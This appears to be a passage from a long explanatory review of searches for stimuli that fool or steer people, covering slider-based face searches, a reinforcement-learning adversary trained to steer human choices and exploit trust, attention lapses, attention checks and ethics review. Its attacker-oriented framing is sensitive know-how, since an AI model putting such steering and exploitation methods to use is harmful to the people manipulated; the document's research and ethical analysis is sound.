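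Harrison and colleagues replaced the two-way choice with a slider. Their largest space was pictures of faces, which they made with StyleGAN, a network that generates realistic photographs of people who do not exist. They reduced its output to ten adjustable numbers and searched for a face that looked, for example, trustworthy.

1. The computer picked ten random values and generated the corresponding face.
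2. Five participants each moved a slider that changed only one of the ten numbers, and stopped where the face looked most trustworthy to them.
3. The computer averaged the five positions, fixed that number at the average and gave the new face to other participants, with the slider now attached to the next number.
4. After ten such steps the participants had set every number once, and the chain started again from the top. It ran for 50 steps, or five full passes.

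One chain therefore took 250 trials. The team ran three chains for each of six adjectives, or 4,500 trials in all, with 293 people from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. Ratings of the faces by 179 other people showed that a single pass of 50 trials had been enough to capture the adjective. If a slider trial lasts 15 seconds, a pass costs $2.50 in wages at $12 an hour. Speech gave a similar result. People adjusted seven properties of a recorded sentence, such as its pitch and speed, to make it sound angry, happy or sad, and the ratings levelled off after one pass of seven steps.

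Why average five answers? In the model behind the method, the probability that someone stops the slider at position i is proportional to

exp(γ ℓᵢ)

where ℓᵢ is how well that position fits the description and γ measures how consistent people are. A low γ produces scattered answers, and a high γ produces answers close to the best position. Combining several people's answers works like raising γ, which turns a method for mapping what people think into one for finding the stimulus they respond to most. Harrison and colleagues tested this on colours, with eight words, five chains per word and 30 steps per chain. That took 1,200 trials with two-way choices, 1,200 with single slider answers and 12,000 with ten slider answers averaged at each step. New participants gave the slider's colours higher ratings than those from the two-way choices, even after an adjustment for the longer slider trials,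 and they rated the averaged version highest.

An attacker could use the face that strangers find most trustworthy to swindle them, because the face only has to fit their stereotype of a trustworthy person. Harrison and colleagues stress that such faces reveal the participants' stereotypes, along with any biases in the generator, and nothing about who deserves trust.

These searches needed few trials because people had strong opinions about the answer and the experimenters had already reduced the problem to between two and ten numbers. Faint changes to photographs meet neither condition. Suppose people comparing the best and worst positions on a slider directly would choose the best 52% of the time. Under the model above, they would stop at the best position only 52/48, or 1.08, times as often as at the worst. Their answers would cover the slider almost evenly, and an average of five would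 land near the middle wherever the best position was. The chain would move almost at random, and the experimenter would again have to pay for thousands of trials per step.

Another way to save money is to ask a language model instead of a person. *Recovering Mental Representations from Large Language Models with Markov Chain Monte Carlo* (2024) gave the colour task to GPT-4, which received an object's name and two of the three numbers in a colour code and had to supply the third. These answers cost very little, but they are evidence about GPT-4. The most direct way to get a model that responds as people do is to train it on people's choices.

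### Searching a model of people

In *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020) wanted a program, which they call an adversary, that could steer people's decisions in simple games. The program could in principle have learned by playing against people, but the team judged this unfeasible because people respond slowly and the program would need too many games.

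They first trained a small neural network to imitate people who had played the game normally, with no adversary. The network takes in a player's past choices and rewards and predicts the next choice. Then they froze the network and trained the adversary against it by reinforcement learning. The adversary tried different moves, received a point whenever the network did what the designers wanted, and gradually came to use the moves that led to more points. Finally, the trained adversary played against new people. During those games, the network took in each person's choices and passed a running summary of them to the adversary, which used it to pick its next move.

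This search was open-loop, but what it produced could still adapt to each person from one choice to the next, unlike a fixed altered photograph.

In the simplest game, players chose between a left and a right square 100 times and saw a smiley face when a choice earned a one-cent reward. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. It had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square, and it tried to make people prefer one of them, the target. The team trained the imitation network on published data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target 70% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from equal rewards.

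In simulated games, the adversary first rewarded the target square until the player had settled on it. It then gave the other square its rewards when the player was unlikely to choose that square, so they went unnoticed. If the player strayed, the adversary briefly rewarded the target square more often. With players who tended to alternate, it learned to place a reward on the other square just after they had left it.

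The players may not have been making a mistake. Staying with the square that has been giving rewards is sensible for someone who can't see the rewards they are missing, so the 70% is better evidence of control over people's behaviour than of faulty reasoning. But the players did miss rewards they could have had, which would be enough for someone trying to exploit them.

Dezfouli and colleagues also trained an adversary against Q-learning, a standard rule that keeps a running estimate of how much reward each option gives. This adversary steered Q-learning players to the target 73.4% of the time, but the network that imitated people only 58.1% of the time. The adversary trained against the imitation network reached 76.4% against that network and 55.2% against Q-learning. An attacker with a poor model of people would therefore have lost most of the effect.

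A second game tested self-control. Players saw 350 shapes in quick succession and had to press the space bar for the common kind (90% of them) and hold back for the rare kind. The adversary could change only the order of the shapes, and it did not see the players' responses. People made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 when the order was random. The adversary had spread the rare shapes through the session but put more of them towards the end, where people in the original data had been more likely to make errors.

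Dezfouli and colleagues call the increase modest, but it may be an underestimate. They kept only players with fewer than 32 errors, about three-quarters of the people in the original data, so the results leave out anyone the adversary caused to make 32 or more. The cut-off also raises the cost of recruitment. The imitation network needed usable data from 770 people, and at that rate the team would have had to recruit more than 1,000.

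The third game was a trust game with ten rounds. In each round, the player received 20 units, worth a cent each, and could give any of them to a partner. The experimenter tripled the amount given, and the partner decided what share to return. The adversary played the partner. It had trained on data from 232 people whose partner had repaid at random. One version aimed to earn as much as possible, and another aimed to leave both sides with equal earnings.

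The greedy version, tested on 209 people, earned significantly more than a random partner or the fair version. It started with generous repayments, up to 75% if the player had handed over very little, then cut them sharply once the player trusted it, and returned nothing in the last round. The fair version, tested on 155 people, narrowed the gap in earnings. The greedy version's success is the paper's clearest example of an exploit, because players handed over money they would not get back.

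To choose the best adversary for one game, in which players make 100 choices between two squares, the team compared 18 training set-ups at nine stages each, running 2,000 simulated games each time. This came to 324,000 games and 32.4 million choices, not counting training. Human participants received a base payment of $0.40 each, so the same number of games with people would have cost about $130,000 before bonuses and fees. The test on 157 people cost $63 in base pay and at most another $79 in bonuses. The data for the imitation network already existed.

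Dezfouli and colleagues acknowledge that the imitation network may predict poorly in the situations the adversary creates, because it learned from ordinary games, where those situations seldom occur. The adversary could then exploit a quirk of the network instead of a weakness in people. This may partly explain why it reached 76.4% against the network but only 70% against people, although the team suggests that differences between the two groups of people could also explain the gap. They kept the networks very small, with at most ten internal units, to reduce the risk.

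They also describe a remedy of testing the adversary on people, adding the new data, retraining the network and repeating. They conjecture that this would often converge on the desired behaviour, but did not try it. Each round would need a few hundred people, so money is unlikely to have been the obstacle.

### The largest paid data sets

A model of people is limited by the data behind it, and a large dataset exists for pictures of everyday objects. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million judgments from 12,340 people. In each trial, a person saw photographs of three objects and picked the odd one out. *Distributed representations of behaviour-derived object dimensions in the human visual system* reports that the participants were paid workers on Mechanical Turk. At five seconds a trial and $12 an hour, 4.70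 million trials would cost about $78,000 in wages. That is too much for most student projects but well within the budget of a large grant, and a company that tests on its own users pays no wages.

Money is therefore not an absolute barrier, but even a data set of this size would cover only a small part of a brute-force search. Testing for a bias of 2 points takes 4,900 trials, so 4.70 million trials would be enough for 959 such tests. They would be enough for about 24,000 tests for a bias of 10 points.

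Hebart and colleagues got more out of their trials by using the answers to some questions to predict the answers to others. Their 1,854 objects can form 1.06 billion sets of three, and testing every set at the same rate would have cost nearly $18 million. They tested 0.4% of the sets and fitted a model that describes each object with 66 numbers, which measure qualities such as how colourful or plant-like it is. The model predicts people's choices for sets that nobody has seen.

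They also found diminishing returns from collecting more judgments. An earlier version of the model, based on 1.46 million judgments, predicted 64.6% of new choices correctly, where guessing would give 33%. The version based on all 4.70 million predicted 64.1%. The extra data improved predictions among similar objects and brought out finer distinctions, raising the number of dimensions from 49 to 66. But Hebart and colleagues doubt that still more judgments of the same kind would be worth the cost.

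What remained was mostly disagreement between people. When many participants judged the same three objects, about 68% of them gave the most common answer, and no model of the average person can predict answers much better than that. When one participant saw the same three objects again a little later, the two answers agreed about 86% of the time, though some people may have remembered their first answer. An attacker with this much money might therefore gain more by studying a few people closely than by recruiting more participants. Hebart and colleagues collected an average of about 380 judgments per person, and a detailed model of one person would need far more, all given while that person is still paying attention.

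## How attention falls over a session and weakens the search

People paid for an hour do not answer with equal care throughout. Performance on long, monotonous tasks tends to fall with time, a decline psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They have studied it for more than 75 years, mostly in people watching for rare signals.

### What declines, and by how much

Norman Mackworth published the first major laboratory studies of how attention falls over time in 1948. In his clock test, people watched a hand that moved round a dial in steps and reported the occasional double step. According to Klein and Feltmate's *The vigilance decrement* (2025), he found that performance reliably declined after the first half hour, whether people were watching or listening for signals. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline, but urging people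 to be especially attentive had no effect.

The size and speed of the decline depend on the task. *Neurophysiological Vigilance Characterisation and Assessment* cites a study in which detection fell by 15% in 30 minutes. According to *Generalized Deep Learning EEG Models for Cross-Participant and Cross-Task Detection*, the decline typically occurs within the first 20 to 35 minutes, with half of it in the first 15, and comes earlier in harder tasks. McCarley and Yamani note in *Hierarchical Bayesian Psychometric Curves Reveal Mechanisms of The Vigilance Decrement* that it sometimes begins within five minutes.

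Researchers disagree about why people miss more signals late in a session. People may lose sensitivity, meaning they get worse at telling signals from non-signals. They may see as well as before but want more certainty before reporting a signal, in which case false alarms fall along with correct detections. Or they may have lapses, which are trials on which they are thinking about something else.

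A 1995 meta-analysis by See and colleagues, which Klein and Feltmate summarise, supported the view that sensitivity falls during a session. It covered 138 experimental conditions from 42 studies, and sensitivity fell in the vast majority of them. The average fall between the first and last part of the session was 0.71 standard deviations.

Thomson and colleagues later objected that much of this loss of sensitivity could be an illusion. In many tasks, people make almost no false alarms from the start. When they become more cautious, their false alarms can barely fall, so the drop in correct detections looks like lost sensitivity. The team asked people to respond to words for four-legged creatures, and for one group they mixed in the names of other creatures as lures. When they analysed only the targets and lures, the loss of sensitivity disappeared but the growing caution remained. Klein and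 Feltmate think it goes too far to apply this explanation to all vigilance tasks, and note that Thomson and colleagues ignored large parts of the literature.

More recent studies separate lapses from other changes by varying the strength of the signal, since someone who misses even an unmistakable signal was probably not attending. *Psychometric Curves Reveal Three Mechanisms of Vigilance Decrement* (2021) used this method on 99 young adults and found evidence of all three changes. An online replication by Gyles, Yusuke and McCarley (2021), *A hierarchical Bayesian analysis of psychometric curve changes in a vigilance task*, compared the first and last four minutes and found decisive evidence of more lapses but only anecdotal evidence of lower sensitivity. In *Deconstructing the Vigilance Decrement* (2026), McCarley and colleagues reported changes in caution, lapses and guessing but none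 in sensitivity.

Lapses probably become more common over a session, though the effect on people's answers may be small. In *Computational Modeling Reveals Minimal Vigilance Changes*, the estimated lapse rate rose over time, but other changes partly offset the rise and the overall effect was modest.

### Depleted or bored

Traditional theories hold that the task uses up a limited supply of attention. Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, describe the main alternatives. On one account, people gradually lose control over their attention, which drifts to unrelated thoughts. On another, they keep comparing the task with other things they could be thinking about, and turn to those when the task is dull. Lupiáñez and colleagues cite new studies in which greater motivation and interest reduced both mind-wandering and the decline in performance. They doubt that any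 single theory will explain everything.

Whether participants are depleted or bored matters to experimenters. Depleted participants must rest or be replaced, whereas bored ones might recover with a bonus or a more interesting task. Mackworth's telephone call seems to favour boredom, since a short call offers little rest, but defenders of depletion can answer that even brief pauses restore some attention. *Periodic performance feedback and cognitive ability interactively mitigate the vigilance decrement* gives evidence against this reply, because feedback reduced the decline and it is unclear why people who received feedback would recover more during a pause than people who did not.

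Feedback is awkward to give in a search for inputs that fool people, because telling participants when an altered picture has misled them would teach them what to look for. Gaziv and colleagues gave feedback only on unaltered pictures, showing a black "x" after each wrong answer.

### Judging pictures at one's own pace

None of the figures above comes from tasks in which people judge altered photographs. A watch-keeper waits for brief, rare signals whose timing they don't control, and may miss one by looking away for a second. In an image experiment, every trial needs an answer, and the participant usually decides when the next trial starts. Participants in the study by Veerabadran and colleagues, for example, had no time limit and pressed the space bar when they were ready to continue.

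Indirect evidence suggests a smaller decline in such tasks. Klein and Feltmate report that Donald Broadbent, reviewing the evidence in 1971, found no decline in detections when the signal stayed in view. Difficulty also matters. In *Vigilance decrement and mind-wandering in sustained attention tasks*, people had to respond to most items and hold back on a few. Their accuracy at holding back fell from 59% to 50% over four blocks of trials when task demands were high, but stayed between 64% and 67% when demands were low.

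People who set their own pace can also slow down when a task gets hard. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) observed this in *SCOOTER*, a standard procedure for testing whether people notice that an image has been altered to fool a network. The alterations had no fixed size limit and included recoloured objects. Across six experiments, 346 people rated pictures on a five-point scale from "definitely modified" to "definitely real". They took about 18 or 19 minutes on average in four of the experiments, and about 23 minutes in the two with the least noticeable alterations. But people can also rush, so Fazlija and colleagues recommend excluding anyone who averages 2.5 seconds or less per image.

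### What lapses do to a measurement

Let λ be the lapse rate, the share of trials on which the person responds without regard to the stimulus. On those trials the answer is a guess, so

observed rate = λ × chance + (1 − λ) × true rate

If people choose between two pictures, chance is 0.5. Subtracting 0.5 from both sides gives

observed rate − 0.5 = (1 − λ) × (true rate − 0.5)

Lapses therefore multiply every bias by 1 − λ. The number of trials needed to detect a bias grows with the inverse square of its size, so lapses multiply the trials needed, and the wage bill, by 1/(1 − λ)². At a lapse rate of 20%, that is about 56% more trials (1/0.64 ≈ 1.56). The table applies this to a picture that attentive people would choose 52% of the time.

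| Lapse rate | Observed share | Trials needed | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 52.0% | 4,900 | none |
| 5% | 51.9% | 5,430 | 11% |
| 10% | 51.8% | 6,050 | 23% |
| 20% | 51.6% | 7,660 | 56% |
| 30% | 51.4% | 10,000 | 104% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 19,600 | 300% |

Lapses in attention probably explain little of why people seem so much harder to fool than networks. Veerabadran and colleagues call inattention a minor factor in their participants' weak response, and the formula supports this. If people's true rate matched the network's 85.3%, they would have to lapse on 94% of trials to produce the 52% observed at the smallest change. With a more believable lapse rate of 20%, the true rate would be 52.5%.

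### When the lapse rate rises during the search

A constant lapse rate shrinks every bias by the same proportion, so a search needs more trials but the same stimulus still looks best. If the lapse rate rises during a session, a weaker stimulus can look better than a stronger one because participants judged it earlier. Suppose picture A would sway 60% of attentive people and picture B 62%. If participants judge A early, with a lapse rate of 5%, the observed share is 59.5%. If they judge B late, with a lapse rate of 30%, the observed share is 58.4%, and the search keeps A.

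In an open-loop experiment, researchers can correct for falling attention by shuffling the stimuli, so that each appears early for some people and late for others. A closed-loop search can't do this, because it builds later stimuli from the answers to earlier ones. Its best candidates come last, when attention is poorest, so the experimenter may conclude that the search has stopped making progress and end it too soon.

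The adaptive staircase has a similar problem. It settles at the strength of change where people are right about 71% of the time. An attentive person would be right 72% of the time where the staircase settles with a lapse rate of 5%, and 80% of the time where it settles with a lapse rate of 30%. As participants tire, the staircase drifts towards stronger changes, and the experimenter may wrongly conclude that people are hard to affect.

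If people are asked whether a picture looks altered, growing caution skews the results in the other direction. As they become reluctant to report anything, they report fewer alterations late in the session, which an attacker could mistake for better camouflage. Asking which of two pictures is altered largely avoids this, because they have to pick one.

As lapses in attention increase, researchers can show the old and new candidates side by side, so that the same inattention affects both. They can also keep showing an early picture for comparison, though this adds trials. A third option is to pass the search from person to person before anyone tires. Harrison and colleagues did this in their search for trustworthy faces, with each person supplying only about 15 trials.

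### What the safeguards cost

Short sessions are the obvious precaution, but every session needs some trials besides the main ones. Gaziv and colleagues used 30 of the 130 trials in each session for warming up, measuring lapses and showing ordinary photographs for comparison. Splitting a session into two of 65, with all 30 extra trials in each, would have left 70 main trials instead of 100 for the same number of paid trials.

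Short breaks can limit the loss of attention while taking up little of the session. Klein and Feltmate describe an early experiment in which people watched for double steps on a clock while also responding to flashes of light. Over the session, they detected fewer signals and responded more slowly, but pauses of 30 seconds every five minutes, about a tenth of the session, markedly reduced both effects.

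Most online experiments also include catch trials, whose answers should be obvious to anyone paying attention. Veerabadran and colleagues gave each person eight. A trial might show an unaltered dog beside an unaltered cat and ask which looked more like a cat. In most versions of the task, the team ended the session and discarded the data after one failure, but the version with two rival targets allowed one failure before the second ended it.

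Fazlija and colleagues included six attention checks among 106 images. Three were badly corrupted pictures that participants should have rated as modified, and three had a written instruction on them to select a particular answer. They excluded participants who failed two.

If lapses are spread evenly over the session and people guess at random when they lapse, their chance of getting past such rules is easy to calculate.

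| Lapse rate | Pass 8 catch trials, out after 1 failure | Pass 8 catch trials, out after 2 failures | Pass the 6 SCOOTER checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 82% | 98% | 98% |
| 20% | 43% | 81% | 80% |
| 50% | 10% | 37% | 32% |
| 100% | 0.4% | 4% | 0.9% |

All three rules exclude nearly everyone who answers entirely at random. The two lenient rules keep about 80% of people who lapse on 20% of trials, and these people raise the required number of trials by 56%. The strict rule excludes more of them, but it also excludes 18% of people who lapse on only 5% of trials.

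Borji points out that even attentive people make mistakes on ordinary photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. A study that uses such photographs as attention checks therefore has to set a lower pass mark, which lets more inattentive people through.

Fazlija and colleagues put all six attention checks in the first three-quarters of the session so that fatigue would not cause people to fail. This is fairer to participants, but it leaves no checks during roughly the last 26 images, when attention is most likely to have fallen.

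Screening can also require researchers to recruit many more people than they can use. In their first experiment, Fazlija and colleagues invited 128 people and could use the data of 74. Only five people were excluded for failing the attention checks. Another 16 failed a test of whether they understood the task, and 17 failed a test for colour-blindness, although everyone had said beforehand that they were not colour-blind. The rest left, did not start or had technical problems. Many of those who failed the colour test had missed the option "I don't see a digit", and the researchers suspect that some of them were inattentive rather than colour-blind.

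An experimenter can also keep inattentive people and correct for their lapses. Gaziv and colleagues measured each participant's lapse rate with ten trials that showed a blue circle or a blue triangle, with "circle" and "triangle" among the nine possible answers. Rearranging the lapse equation gives

true rate = (observed rate − λ × chance) / (1 − λ)

The correction restores the average size of an effect but not the lost information, so the experiment still needs the extra trials. Ten trials are also very few for measuring one person. Someone who lapses 10% of the time has a 39% chance of getting all ten right and looking perfectly attentive. These errors largely cancel across all 119 participants, so the estimate is good enough for a group average but not for a search tailored to an individual. A single lapse rate for the whole session also can't correct for lapses that become more frequent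 as the session goes on.

### Participants who are not people

In online experiments, software may also be answering for the participant. Fazlija and colleagues list web robots among the hazards their attention checks should catch. A program that clicks at random would almost certainly fail these checks, but a model that can read text in pictures could follow the written instructions, and it would not get tired.

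Replacing human raters with a model would also save money. Fazlija and colleagues tested GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts pictures, as a possible substitute by having it rate their images, at about a sixth of a US cent each. Rating all 106 images in a session would therefore cost about 18 cents, while a participant earned about £2.70 for 18 minutes.

GPT-4o's answers differed from people's in ways that would distort a search. For the least noticeable of the six attacks, people rated the altered pictures −0.52 on average, on a scale from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real), while GPT-4o rated them +0.50. A panel of respondents who answered like GPT-4o would have led the experimenters to believe that the attack mostly escaped notice.

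In the lapse model, bad answers are random guesses that move results towards chance, but automated answers can move results away from it. If software chose the matching picture on 85.3% of trials, as the network did, and people had no preference, software would need to supply only about 6% of the answers to produce an overall figure of 52%. Automated answers are unlikely to explain Veerabadran and colleagues' result, because they published in August 2023, before picture-reading chatbots were widely available. Anyone repeating the experiment online now would have to rule out such answers.

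### A few people for many sessions

Researchers can have a few people return many times instead of recruiting hundreds of strangers for ten minutes each. For the Natural Scenes Dataset, neuroscientists had a small group of volunteers view photographs in a brain scanner over many sessions.

A participant who returned every day would suit a closed-loop search. At 100 main trials a day, they would complete 5,000 in 50 days, enough to detect a 52% preference in that one person if the trials were independent. Ten lapse trials a day over the same period would let the experimenter estimate a 10% lapse rate to within about 1.4 percentage points, compared with 10 points from a single session. The computer could refit its model of the person overnight and prepare new pictures for the morning, and the participant could stop each day before their attention faded. The published experiments that tailored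 pictures to individuals stopped after one such update.

But observers can also improve with practice. Klein and Feltmate recount an exchange at a 1961 symposium, where a researcher reported that observers made more correct detections and fewer false ones from one day to the next. Broadbent explained that this meant they were discriminating better, not that their caution had changed. After 50 days of looking at subtly altered photographs, a volunteer may notice things that a passer-by would miss. The search might then overlook changes that fool ordinary people, or find ones that fool only this volunteer. The experimenter would still have to test the results on other people.

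### The errors that screening removes

Researchers use breaks, catch trials and exclusions to measure people at their most attentive. That makes sense for a study of perception, but an attacker has no reason to avoid people who are tired.

People searching for a target among other objects also miss it more often when targets are rare, which researchers call the low-prevalence effect. Klein and Feltmate describe a related 1969 experiment by Alan Baddeley and Peter Colquhoun. People saw a row of six discs every two seconds and had to report when one was slightly larger than the rest. The experimenters varied how often this happened, from 2% of rows to 36%. When larger discs were rarer, people missed a higher proportion of them and also raised false alarms less often.

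Experiments on altered pictures are at the other extreme. Half of the photographs in the main test by Fazlija and colleagues were altered, and the participants knew they were supposed to spot alterations. They noticed all six attacks. In daily life, hardly any photographs have been altered to deceive a classifier and few people are looking for signs of it, so the same pictures might well go unnoticed.

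Defenders of human robustness can reply that these errors are failures to look, not misperceptions. A baggage screener who misses a knife because her mind has wandered has not mistaken it for an umbrella. Harry Jerison and Ronald Pickett drew a similar distinction in 1963, stressing the observer's decision whether to attend to the display at all. The lapse model supports the reply, since lapses add random answers rather than pushing people towards a particular wrong one. The reply would be weaker if See and colleagues were right that sensitivity itself declines, because tired people would then see less well even when they looked. The recent studies that find more lapses but little or no loss of sensitivity strengthen it.

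The reply works for adversarial examples in the narrow sense, where the changed picture has to cause the wrong answer. It works less well for exploits in general, because an attacker can also choose when to present something. Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary, for example, moved rare shapes towards the end of the self-control game.

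## How consent and ethics review decide which stimuli may be shown

An experimenter who wants to test people when they are tired, as an attacker might, must first get their agreement, and usually needs an ethics board's approval before asking for it. In the United States, the main rules are the Common Rule, a set of regulations on research with people that many federal agencies share. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) publishes its version as part 46 of title 45 of the Code of Federal Regulations (45 CFR 46).

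In an imaginary study, a psychologist at an American university has a federal grant to search for pictures that change what people see. She plans to recruit 300 adults online for 30 minutes each. A computer will alter photographs of animals to try to make participants see a different animal, record which animal they name, and use their answers to make the next pictures.

### The imagined search under US rules

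The Common Rule applies to systematic studies that aim at general knowledge and collect information about living people, for example by interacting with them. A neural network is not a person, so Gaziv and colleagues needed approval only to show people the results, not to attack the surrogate. The rule covers only research that a federal agency conducts or supports. Most universities also send their other research on people to a review board, while companies that pay for their own experiments often don't have to.

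Reviewers next check whether a study poses only minimal risk, meaning that the expected harm or discomfort is no more likely or severe than what people encounter in daily life or in routine physical or psychological examinations. Showing people animal photographs for half an hour easily meets this standard.

The application then takes one of three routes. The slowest is a meeting of the full board, which HHS rules require to have at least five members, including a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. In expedited review, the chair or an experienced member reviews the application alone. This route is open to minimal-risk studies of the kinds on a set list, which includes studies of perception. The reviewer may approve a study or ask for changes but may not reject it. The third route is exemption, which frees a study from most of the HHS requirements.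 Researchers don't normally declare their own work exempt, so the psychologist would still have to fill in a form and wait for the board or its staff to agree.

The exemption for "benign behavioral interventions" in section 46.104(d)(3) suits the psychologist best. It was introduced in the revised rules that took effect on January 21, 2019, according to Oregon State University. In the October 2020 edition, HHS defines such interventions as "brief in duration, harmless, painless, not physically invasive" and unlikely to do significant lasting harm. The researcher must also have no reason to expect that participants will find them offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who agree beforehand, and the data may consist only of their spoken, written or typed answers and audio or video recordings. The psychologist can meet the exemption's privacy condition by not recording participants'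 identities. One of the regulation's examples is playing an online game, which is similar to guessing the animal in a picture.

In guidance approved in July 2017, a committee that advises HHS on research with people said that a "brief" intervention should take between a few minutes and a few hours, all on one day. Data collection may take longer, so a five-hour visit can qualify if the intervention is one hour of memory and attention exercises. If the intervention and the data collection are hard to separate, however, the whole activity has to be brief. They can't be separated in a closed-loop search, so 50 daily sessions with the same person would fall outside the exemption, even though no single day is riskier than a session that qualifies.

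The committee accepts mild discomfort, such as boredom, nerves about performance and the stress of a timed task, so an experimenter may tire people out. It is stricter about equipment. Using a blood-pressure cuff or an EEG cap, which records brain activity from the scalp, rules out the exemption, but filming eye movements does not. The researcher may alter what people see and hear, but not with noise or light extreme enough to be harmful, painful or distressing.

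The table applies these rules to some variants of the imagined search. A cautious board could choose a stricter route than the one shown.

| Variant | Likely route | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| One 30-minute online session with animal photographs | Exempt | Brief and harmless, typed answers only |
| The same photographs every day for 50 days | Expedited | Minimal risk, but not brief |
| One session with an EEG cap | Expedited | Sensors on the body |
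| One session with 15-year-olds | Expedited | The exemption covers only adults |
| Patterns chosen because they might make people dizzy | Full board | The expected discomfort may exceed minimal risk |

Britain has no general statute equivalent to the Common Rule for psychology experiments on healthy adults. Universities run their own ethics committees, which funders and journals expect researchers to use, and many approve low-risk projects on a short form. The psychologist would probably have little difficulty there too. But she couldn't cite a national list of exemptions, so more would depend on her university's policy and on whoever applied it.

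### How the published experiments got through

Elsayed and colleagues obtained an exemption from an outside review board, though their participants still gave informed consent. Their 2018 paper came out before the exemption for benign interventions took effect, so the board must have relied on an older category. Gaziv and colleagues worked under an approved protocol with no more than minimal risk, kept participants anonymous and let them leave at any time. The university's board ruled that all the experiments in *Visual Persuasion*, which involved 154 people, were exempt. Northeastern University's board approved the study in *Extreme Image Transformations Affect Humans and Machines Differently* (2022), in which 32 people recruited online looked at distorted pictures at their own pace.

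None of these papers reports difficulty with an ethics board. The pictures that made about 90% of people's answers wrong passed review as minimal risk, so boards seem to approve harmless image changes easily. But a study that a board blocked would probably never have become a paper, so the published papers would report little difficulty even if boards had blocked some studies.

Some experiments with adversarial examples may not have gone to a board. *Ethical Testing in the Real World* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2020) examined seven papers on hats, clothing, patches and glasses that fool person detectors or face recognition. The targets were machines, and people only wore the items. None of the seven papers discussed consent procedures or formal approval. The researchers may still have sought approval, but Albert and colleagues suggest that they may have tested the items on themselves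 or their friends without thinking of them as participants. Worry about harm can limit a sample even where no board is involved. In one of the papers, the researchers shone infrared light at the wearer's face and wrote that they had kept the number of volunteers small because of possible medical risks.

### Pictures that no reviewer has seen

Ethics boards normally judge a study partly by its materials, such as the questionnaire or the set of photographs. In principle, they can do the same for an open-loop search. Dujmović and colleagues started one experiment with 10,000 generated images and looked for ones that at least nine of ten networks labelled the same way. The first author then checked the candidates to remove any that really did show the named object, and the team settled on 20. This check would also have caught an upsetting image.

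Checking images by eye doesn't scale well. Gaziv and colleagues made up to nine altered versions of a photograph, one that pushed the network away from the right answer and one that pushed it toward each of the eight wrong animals. They used 14 sizes of change and four networks, so every combination would come to 504 versions of a single photograph. A reviewer who spent five seconds on each would need 42 minutes. In a closed-loop search, there may be no images to review in advance, because each one is created moments before the participant sees it.

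If the pictures don't exist yet at the time of review, a board can approve only the procedure for making them. A researcher could submit the starting photographs, the target animals that the computer may steer them towards, the perturbation budget (the limit on changes to pixel values), and the conditions for stopping the experiment. A small budget is reassuring, since a photograph of an omelette still shows an omelette after every pixel value changes by at most 2 steps out of 255. But the size of the pixel changes doesn't predict how distressing a picture will be. If Gaziv and colleagues had included spiders and snakes among their targets, some participants might have been upset.

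An ethics board has even less to base its decision on when a generator makes pictures from scratch. A reviewer could have looked at the extremes of each of the ten numbers that controlled Harrison and colleagues' faces, but would still not have seen most of the combinations.

### Agreeing to an effect that nobody has found yet

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019), a study of visible changes to photographs, used a University of Wisconsin–Madison consent form. The form described up to 34 questions about photos and about when changes to them are visible, and it stated, "We don't anticipate any risks to you". This was easy to say because participants only had to notice changes.

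A psychologist searching for pictures that fool people can't tell participants beforehand what effect the pictures will have, because the study is meant to find that out. She can honestly describe the task, the length of the session and the kind of picture, and add that she is using a computer to try to make people see the wrong animal. But people who know this will probably look harder, so she would be measuring how well forewarned people resist being fooled. Veerabadran and colleagues told participants to use their own perceptual judgment and said that a machine would be doing the same task for comparison. This was true, and it gave nobody a reason to be on guard. An experimenter who actively conceals the aim is subject to the stricter rules on deception.

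Consent can also go out of date during a study. Under the Common Rule, researchers must, where appropriate, promise to tell participants about significant new findings that might affect their willingness to continue. Such findings tend to emerge over months in a drug trial, but in a closed-loop search the fortieth participant may see much stronger pictures than the first participant saw earlier that afternoon, even though both signed the same consent form.

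One remedy is to describe in advance the strongest effect the search will be allowed to reach, even if no one expects to reach it, and to stop there. This is fair to participants, but it limits the effects the study can find. If a psychologist promises to stop at mild dizziness, her paper can't report anything worse, even if the next picture would have caused it.

### When the search succeeds

The exemption for benign interventions depends partly on what the researcher knows. At the outset, the psychologist has no reason to think that her pictures will upset or hurt anybody. If the search then finds a pattern that makes several participants feel sick, she does have a reason, and the exemption no longer applies. She would have to stop and apply for review, by the full board if the discomfort goes beyond that of daily life.

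A search for pictures of animals that people misname could work perfectly and remain exempt, because nobody is worse off for having briefly taken a dog for a bird. The exemption is in doubt when the effect is itself unpleasant, humiliating or lasting. The advisers to HHS give an example of each case. A study of how people look at six magazine photographs of mildly sad, happy, surprised, frightened and worried faces can be exempt. A study in which students use a simulated dating app and all get rejected cannot, because many will feel ashamed even after they learn that it was staged. A search for the pictures with the greatest emotional effect could begin with the magazine photographs and end with something far more upsetting, without any change to the written protocol.

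The psychologist could try to catch this early by showing each new batch of pictures to a few people and asking how they feel. This would reveal common reactions but would probably miss rare ones. If a picture makes a fraction p of people ill, the chance that n pilot participants all feel fine is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 20, the chance of seeing no cases is about 82%, so the pilot would usually suggest wrongly that the batch is safe. To have a 95% chance of seeing at least one case, she would need to test a single batch on about 300 people, her entire sample.

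Some researchers worry more about people outside the study. Gaziv and colleagues warn that their findings could help malicious actors disrupt people's perception without their consent. Veerabadran and colleagues ask whether someone could alter a photograph to make a person look more trustworthy, with an effect that is slight on each viewer but reliable across a population. Ethics boards can do little about this because the Common Rule instructs them not to count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge among the risks of the research, so a board could properly approve a search as harmless to its 300 participants even if the result could later mislead millions.

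### How the right to leave changes the data

Participants may withdraw at any time, and online they can do so by closing the browser. Withdrawals matter little in most image experiments. The pictures Zhou and Firestone used, for example, contained nothing that would make people quit. They excluded people who quit early, sent incomplete data or clicked through too fast, and kept 1,595 of 1,800 recruits. Every result held when they reversed the exclusions, although this check couldn't include answers that people never gave.

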